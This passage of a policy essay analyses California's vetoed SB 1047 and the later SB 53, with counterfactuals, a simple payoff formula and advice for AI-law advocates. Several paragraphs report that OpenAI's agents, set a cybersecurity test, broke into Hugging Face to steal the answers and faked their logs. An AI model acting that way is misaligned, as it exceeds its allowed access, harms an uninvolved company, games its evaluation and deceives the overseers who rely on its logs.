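| Main test for coverage | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Annual revenue above $500 million | A model that took at least $100 million of computing power to train | Annual revenue above $500 million |
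| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents to the state | 72 hours | 72 hours | None; developers set their own terms | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

In Illinois, the bill that used SB 1047's language stalled, while the one that used SB 53's language passed. One state is not enough to show that the choice of language made the difference, especially since OpenAI had become much friendlier to state laws by 2026.

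### Two versions of 2024 without SB 1047

"Without SB 1047" could mean that Wiener proposed something milder in 2024, or that he proposed nothing. The two lead to very different places.

Wiener had little reason to write a disclosure bill in early 2024. His 2023 outline included strong liability, hardly anyone had objected to it, and he expected an ordinary fight. If he had introduced a disclosure bill that February, Newsom might well have signed it in September, alongside the other AI disclosure laws he approved that month. California would have had something like SB 53 a year sooner, and SB 1047 would look like a needless delay by comparison. But this scenario relies on knowledge that Wiener gained only from SB 1047's defeat.

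If Wiener had left frontier AI alone, Newsom would have had no veto to explain and probably no expert group on frontier rules. Bores and Didech would have had no California text to adapt. The idea of compulsory safety frameworks would still have existed, because the European Union was developing its code under a law first proposed in 2021, and AI companies had promised frameworks in Seoul. Another California legislator could have taken up the idea, but to match SB 53's timing, they would have had to find sponsors, draft the text and get it past the industry's first serious opposition in a single session. A law seems more likely to have passed in 2026, after AI agents had begun hacking companies.

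So California could have passed a law like SB 53 without SB 1047, which means SB 1047 was not strictly necessary. But for such a law to pass by the end of 2025, either Wiener would have needed unusual foresight or someone else would have had to move unusually fast.

### Does a veto usually help the next bill?

If vetoes often helped later laws pass, other technology bills that Newsom vetoed should also have led to laws, but his record is mixed.

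The strongest counterexample is a pair of bills on self-driving trucks. In 2023 the legislature passed AB 316, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, which would have required a trained person on board every heavy autonomous truck. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate such vehicles. Much as with SB 1047, he also set up a process to follow the veto, telling the state's labour agency to consult on how to soften the effect on jobs. The legislature passed a very similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that too, within days of vetoing SB 1047. However, Aguiar-Curry conceded much less between her two bills than Wiener did between his.

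Legislation on children's chatbots fits the optimistic view better. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to keep children away from companion chatbots that might harm them. He worried that it could effectively ban minors from using such products, and he promised to work on another bill in 2026. The following September he signed 13 bills on how children and teenagers use social media and AI, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026). One of them makes companies liable if they fail to protect a child from harm, so Newsom evidently did not object in principle to holding technology companies liable. The veto was not the only influence here either, since he had signed a different law on companion chatbots on the day he vetoed AB 1064.

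Newsom made no such promise when he vetoed SB 7, a 2025 bill by Jerry McNerney on employers' use of automated systems to manage and dismiss workers. He first wanted to see whether new rules from the state's privacy agency worked.

In this small sample, a governor's written promise of legislation is a better sign that a law will follow than the veto itself. The promise may not cause the law, because a governor who offers to write a bill is probably already willing to sign one. Newsom vetoed roughly 190 bills in 2024, and people rarely write about the ones that led nowhere, so the sample may overrepresent vetoes that were followed by laws.

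### If Newsom had signed SB 1047

If Newsom had instead signed SB 1047, SB 53 would not exist in its present form. SB 1047's supporters care most about this comparison, and the 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made it much less abstract.

Three people made this case to Mission Local, including the former OpenAI employee who estimated that the veto lost about two years. Nathan Calvin of Encode said California could have started setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because several of its provisions could have applied.

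The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 gives Wiener a good argument about reporting. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any "artificial intelligence safety incident", which includes a model autonomously doing something no user requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model. OpenAI's agents had been given a cybersecurity test, but nobody asked them to break into another company to steal the answers. SB 1047's reporting duty has no exception for incidents during tests, whereas SB 53's category for deceptive models does.

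Two conditions could have been disputed. First, the models had to exceed the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost. OpenAI has trained at least one model above the computing threshold, but the models involved in the hack may not all have met both thresholds. Second, the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the hack revealed a danger but did not increase it. The Attorney General could have replied that agents loose on the internet, attacking a real company and faking their logs, did increase the danger. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, but a court might have disagreed.

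Calvin's claim about prevention is harder to support. SB 1047's ban on using unreasonably dangerous models exempted use exclusively for training or "reasonable evaluation", and the hack began in an internal test. Other duties would have applied from before training began, including security measures, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. None of them guaranteed that OpenAI would find the software flaw its agents exploited, and a shutdown would have required someone to notice the problem and decide to act. The first annual audit would have been due in 2026, possibly after the hack.

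SB 1047 would have made more difference to the investigation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, but limited the outside researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Calvin said that what the company knew, and when, was still an open question. Under SB 1047, auditors would have had access to the unredacted material they needed, and the Attorney General could have read their full report.

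The two-year estimate assumes that SB 1047 would have survived intact. Companies might have challenged it in court, and by its own terms it would not have applied where federal law preempted it. When Congress debated the moratorium in 2025, the moratorium's supporters could have pointed to a California law that imposed real liability, which might have won them more votes.

Newsom's office answered the criticism by pointing to SB 53, which had not required OpenAI to report the hack. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret signing a 2024 letter against SB 1047. Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead, through an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. His argument is about who should make the rules and does not contradict Wiener on what SB 1047 would have covered. Two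 years after the letter, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

### What else changed between the two decisions

Public support cannot by itself explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025, because it was present in both years. Government Technology reported that SB 1047 already had significant public support in 2024. People may have cared more about AI a year later, but there is little sign that this was decisive.

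Newsom already had political ambitions when he vetoed SB 1047, but the change of president since then had made a contrast with Washington more valuable to him. That would have made some AI law attractive to him even if he had not vetoed one before.

Evidence of danger from AI grew between the two decisions, and it would have grown without SB 1047. Newsom had asked for evidence in his veto message, and his experts collected it in a report that legislators could quote. A document the New York State Senate published to support the RAISE Act cites that report alongside the International AI Safety Report's warnings about AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Without the veto, the same facts would have been available, but with less official backing in California.

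The last change is that no group of Democrats comparable to SB 1047's opponents campaigned publicly against SB 53. In August 2024, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047 and calling its concerns "hypothetical". Pelosi also opposed the bill, as did London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. Tech:NYC's *What New York Can Learn from California's AI Safety Bill Failure* (2024) describes Breed as one of Newsom's closest allies. Mission Local writes that "Newsom listened" to the letter, but the fact that he vetoed the bill afterward does not show that the letter persuaded him. The letter did make a veto easier to defend within his party.

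Newsom's allies kept quiet in 2025 partly because Wiener had removed the liability and the shutdown requirement, which left them less to oppose. The proposed federal moratorium probably helped too, because a California Democrat who attacked a state AI law that summer would have sounded like the Republicans who wanted to ban such laws. These causes can work together, and a 2019 addendum to Collier's article makes the same point about rival explanations in general.

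### What people expected after the veto

Some observers predicted in 2024 that the veto would help. Less than three weeks after the veto, Bailey (2024) wrote in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* that it "could pave the way for more pragmatic AI safety policies". He wanted more research, transparency and consensus-building, which is broadly what happened in Sacramento over the next year. His forecast was fairly safe, since Newsom had already promised legislation and announced his expert group.

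Tech:NYC, a technology trade association, expected New York legislators to consider a bill like SB 1047 in their next session, and they did. Tech:NYC criticised SB 1047's shutdown requirement as very burdensome, and Bores left it out of the New York bill. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in early 2025 that even the lightest regulation would provoke massive lobbying. The lobbying in New York was massive, but the campaign against SB 53 was quieter than she might have expected.

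Some supporters of SB 1047 were much more pessimistic. They feared that no second attempt would follow, because bills that keep coming back usually have a powerful interest behind them, and that other states would not imitate a failed bill. But SB 1047 proved more useful to people drafting later bills than these supporters had expected. Wiener introduced SB 53 little more than three months after SB 1047's defeat, and Didech copied SB 1047's findings into an Illinois bill the same year.

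Bailey also thought, wrongly, that talk of catastrophic risk was giving way to a more measured debate. SB 53 is built around a definition of catastrophic risk, New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition, and by late 2026 Newsom himself was asking for a kill switch.

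## What does each explanation imply for advocates' tactics?

Each explanation for SB 53's passage supports different advice for advocates of AI laws, some of it conflicting. If the defeat of SB 1047 made the later law possible, a group in another state might open with a demanding bill even though it expects the bill to fail. If SB 53 passed mainly because it asked for less, the same group should skip the demanding bill and save a year.

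| If this mattered most | Advocates should | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 asked less of companies | Open with a modest bill | Trying for a stronger law while one might pass |
| Newsom had refused a larger request | Open with an ambitious bill | Avoiding a fight that organises opponents |
| The expert report | Press for a commission and leave room in a bill for its advice | Acting quickly |
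| Companies' softer opposition | Negotiate with them early | Opening modestly, since companies may ignore a bill that does not worry them |
| The failure of the federal moratorium | Defend state authority in Washington | Offering a state law as the national standard |
| The incidents of 2026 | Prepare text for use after an incident | Nothing, unless advocates wait for the incident |

Advocates have little reason to introduce an ambitious bill just to have it vetoed, and the chance that it will pass is a better reason. In experiments, people who had refused a large request were only slightly more likely to agree to a smaller one, and Wiener did not plan for SB 1047 to be vetoed.

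### When is an ambitious opening worth it?

Suppose an ambitious bill would become law with probability s and would be worth V. If it fails, the group tries a modest bill a year later, which becomes law with probability m′. The modest law is worth v if it passes straight away, and v − d after the delay. If the group opens with the modest bill instead, it becomes law with probability m. On average, the ambitious opening is better when

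sV + (1 − s)m′(v − d) > mv

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for California. Suppose the modest law is worth 10 points, the ambitious one is worth 30, and a year's delay subtracts 2. The ambitious bill has a 10% chance of passing, and the modest bill has a 60% chance if it goes first. Opening with the modest bill is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points.

| Effect of the defeat on the modest bill | m′ | Ambitious opening | Modest opening | Better choice |
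|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 8 = 7.32 | 6 | Ambitious |
| Halves its chances | 30% | 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 8 = 5.16 | 6 | Modest |

The two openings are equally good when m′ is about 42%. So an ambitious opening can be the right choice even if losing makes the next bill harder to pass.

This comparison understates the value of the modest opening, though, because it allows only one attempt. If the group could reintroduce a failed modest bill a year later with the same 60% chance, the modest opening would be worth 6 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 8 = 7.92 points. The ambitious opening would then be better only if its defeat raised the modest bill's chances above about 68%.

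The ambitious bill's chance of passing can matter more than how its defeat would affect later bills. The day before the veto, prediction markets implied a 33% chance that SB 1047 would become law. With s at 33% and the other values unchanged, the chance of winning outright is worth 9.9 points, so the ambitious opening is better even if losing would rule out any later law. SB 1047's chances were probably lower when Wiener introduced it, since it still had to pass both houses. But supporters who valued it far above a transparency law had good reason to try for it, whether or not a defeat would help them later.

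Anyone who thinks SB 1047 was harmful would give V a low or negative value. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called it the worst of more than 700 American AI proposals because of the liability it placed on developers, according to Fortune (2024). If V is −10 in the original example, the ambitious opening is better only if m′ exceeds 97%.

Stock prices offer little support for his view. After the veto, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose on average by about as much as the Nasdaq index. If investors had expected SB 1047 to do serious damage, those shares should have risen more, because the veto removed a one-in-three chance of the bill becoming law. However, the share prices of such large companies are weak evidence of how the bill would have affected startups or open models.

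### What does a visible defeat cost?

The formula includes the losses from delay, but a public fight also changes what opponents do next. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, started with $100 million to support friendly politicians and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future itself raised $25 million in the first quarter, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

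Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* points out that the same firm had led the campaign against SB 1047. This does not show the bill caused the new spending, because the cryptocurrency industry had already shown that such committees could help elect a friendly Congress. The AI industry might have organised just as quickly if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

The industry learned from SB 1047's defeat that fighting hard could work. After the veto, some supporters warned that the bill was the best deal technology companies would ever get and that the next one would be harsher, but the next one was much milder. Companies that had refused to compromise in 2024 got better terms in 2025, so they now have less reason to believe such warnings.

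The fight also organised the bill's supporters. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) describes reported spending by Public First Action, an advocacy group with substantial funding from Anthropic. Wiener then beat Connie Chan, whom Nancy Pelosi had endorsed, according to *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (CBS News, 2026). But Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, lost a race for Congress in June, according to *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (Strauss, 2026).

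Two local elections cannot show whether sponsoring an AI bill helps or harms a career. Industry money can also become a campaign issue. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) found that technology-funded committees mostly won by backing Democrats in safe districts. But Jackie Elward won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco after a committee funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting her opponent.

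Wiener told TechCrunch that groups had spent millions over the years trying to defeat him, and that this had never really affected how he approached policy. A newer legislator with a less secure seat might be more cautious. Advocates should therefore weigh the political risk to the bill's author, especially if they expect to need the same person for a second attempt.

### Whom should advocates negotiate with, and when?

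Wiener tried to consult companies before introducing SB 1047 and got little response. Companies have little reason to study a bill they expect to die, so negotiating early may work only if the bill worries them. This is a reason not to start with a modest bill, but a weaker one than it was in 2024, because advocates in other states can now read the companies' letters about SB 1047 and SB 53 without having to provoke new ones. Tech Brew's *What California’s landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) describes state legislators learning from the SB 1047 fight which measures the industry was most likely to oppose.

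The governor's objections mattered more than the companies'. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Advocates should press a governor to state any objections before the final votes, though the governor may prefer to keep quiet to avoid pressure from both sides.

An expert commission is one way around this problem, because it gets a governor to commit to a process before there is a final bill to judge. Advocates should ask for a deadline that leaves time to legislate and for members whom opponents respect. They should also let the governor take credit. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) presents the law as following the advice of Newsom's own experts.

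But a governor may see no need for a commission until a controversial bill creates that need. The experts may also recommend nothing useful, or report too late. A group with a modest bill that the governor already seems willing to sign should not wait for a commission.

Negotiating also involves concessions. Soon after the veto, Dean Ball, a policy analyst and critic of SB 1047, suggested splitting it into smaller proposals on subjects such as audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Some supporters doubted that this would help, because they had already weakened the bill considerably and thought its opponents had ignored the concessions and misrepresented it. They wanted to know which opponents would change their minds in response to further concessions.

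Ball, who had by then worked at the White House, told TechCrunch that SB 53 was a "victory for reasonable voices". KQED wrote that Anthropic's endorsement might help convince Newsom to sign it. Many trade associations still objected, so the concessions were more useful for winning a few credible supporters than for silencing opponents.

Advocates should therefore try to trade each concession for something definite, such as a public endorsement or a promise not to ask for a veto. The public record does not show what Wiener received for the September cuts. When the San Francisco Public Press investigated the late changes, a legislative committee withheld its direct communications with his office under an exemption that allowed but did not require this. Private bargaining can make compromise easier, but it also leaves a bill's supporters unable to judge whether they got enough in return for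 their concessions.

### Should advocates say how dangerous they think AI is?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thinks SB 1047 was too timid about the danger. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls advising the bill's drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for strong regulation to prevent it.

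A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 took its defeat as evidence that Soares was wrong, and thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He cites Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who argued that regulation would help China or protect established companies from competitors. He thinks such politicians had not understood that advocates were worried about extinction, and that people who expect AI to kill everyone seem "fishy" when they ask only for annual reports.

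Soares describes SB 1047 as more or less a reporting bill, but this leaves out its duty of care, its shutdown requirement and the state's power to sue, which were the provisions companies fought hardest. He also accepts that the veto could not settle the argument, since he and his friend had each interpreted it to fit what they already believed.

Other people who worry about AI taking over replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. They could not see which opponents would have switched to supporting it, since the companies and investors who lobbied Newsom would not have.

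Soares partly agrees. He recalls expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admits that hindsight may have affected his memory. The two sides therefore differ partly over what a bill is for. In the formula, Soares's advice may lower s, and it is worth following only if it raises V or the chances of later bills enough to compensate.

His evidence that people respond well to candour comes largely from early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book privately. A politician who will not endorse a book in public is unlikely to vote for a bill based on it. His friend also cautioned that courage might not have worked in 2023,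 even though it worked in 2025.

Newsom's change of direction in 2026 fits the critics' view better. He asked for shutdown proposals after AI agents had hacked companies, and there is little sign that blunter language from advocates persuaded him. Soares could answer that candid warnings prepared people to take the hacks seriously, but that would be hard to prove or disprove.

Advocates can also be candid without making the bill more demanding. They can tell a legislator that they fear extinction and that incident reporting is only a first step. That would remove the mismatch that Soares finds suspicious, but it would also support the industry's argument that a modest law leads to stricter ones. Advocates who want stricter laws should probably accept that drawback, because opponents will make the argument anyway and a hidden aim would do more damage if it came out later.

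### Who should bargain, and who should apply pressure?

It is hard for one organisation to both negotiate and apply public pressure well, because negotiators have to accept compromises that a pressure group has to be free to criticise. The experiments on radical flanks give some support to separating the roles, but only where the pressure group uses radical tactics.

SB 53's supporters described the bill in different ways. In July 2025 Encode AI, which sponsored it, called it a "common-sense consensus". At the signing, Sacha Haworth of the advocacy group Tech Oversight California told Tech Policy Press that the bill was a victory for a movement to hold "Big Tech CEOs accountable". KQED reported that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups also wrote to Newsom in support. No public evidence shows that the supporters planned these different roles, but the difference let Encode sound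 reasonable to companies while others reminded Newsom that people were angry with the companies.

Encode had recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the campaign for SB 1047. After the veto, some of the bill's supporters wanted to go much further and form a broad alliance with unions and critics of the technology industry. Ball warned that this could turn AI safety into an ordinary anti-technology cause. Defenders of the idea answered that allies need not agree about everything, and that they had earned some trust on the left by fighting large companies over SB 1047. Wiener kept SB 53 narrow, so it did not test the broader approach.

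Separating the roles is also risky, because negotiators may protect what they care about most and trade away the rest. CalCompute, which Economic Security California Action had long championed, survived the negotiations over SB 53, while audits and protection for contractors did not. But CalCompute imposed no burden on developers, so its survival may have had little to do with who was negotiating. Still, groups outside the talks should tell the negotiators beforehand which cuts would make them withdraw their support.

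### Defending state authority and preparing for incidents

A state law has little effect if Congress stops the state from enforcing it. Encode therefore also worked in Washington, where it ran a coalition of more than 200 organisations against the 2025 moratorium, according to AI News (2025). A small group in one state can leave most of this work to such coalitions, since every state benefits when they succeed. The group may help most if it can recruit local Republicans, who were among the moratorium's most determined opponents.

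Advocates are in an awkward position when they defend state laws while also proposing them as national standards. In February 2026 Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He had earlier told Frazier and colleagues that he did not want a watered-down federal law that overrode the states. Advocates who offer a modest state law as a model should therefore ask for a federal minimum that states can exceed.

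Preparing text for use after an incident conflicts least with the other advice, because a group can help pass a modest law now and keep stronger provisions ready. The requirement to report any theft of a model's weights, which SB 53 lost in September 2025, is an obvious candidate. Timing matters as much as drafting. The Hugging Face hack became public late in California's 2026 session, and the legislature ended the session without widening SB 53's list of reportable incidents. A placeholder bill, like the one Wiener introduced in January 2025, would let legislators add prepared text without restarting the legislative process.

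An incident can also change the earlier calculation by raising s. But advocates cannot know when an incident will happen or whether their bill's text will fit it, so waiting for one is a poor substitute for passing something first.

### One governor and one state

All this advice relies heavily on the decisions of one governor, who had his own promises, ambitions and allies to consider. Transformer notes that Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, publicly supported AI regulation, while his longtime ally Ron Conway, an investor, might have pushed him the other way. In 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom rejected about 18% of the bills passed in the final days of the session, and CalMatters (2025) notes that his veto rate that year was above his historical average.

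State procedures can matter just as much. New York's governor could negotiate amendments to the RAISE Act after it passed, so its supporters could start with an ambitious bill and get a milder law without first losing a year. California's governor had to accept or reject SB 1047 as written. An ambitious first bill is therefore less risky in a state where governors routinely negotiate changes after a bill passes.

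In a state where the legislature is the main obstacle, an ambitious bill may never reach the governor. Advocates there would learn more from counting likely votes than from copying California's sequence of bills.
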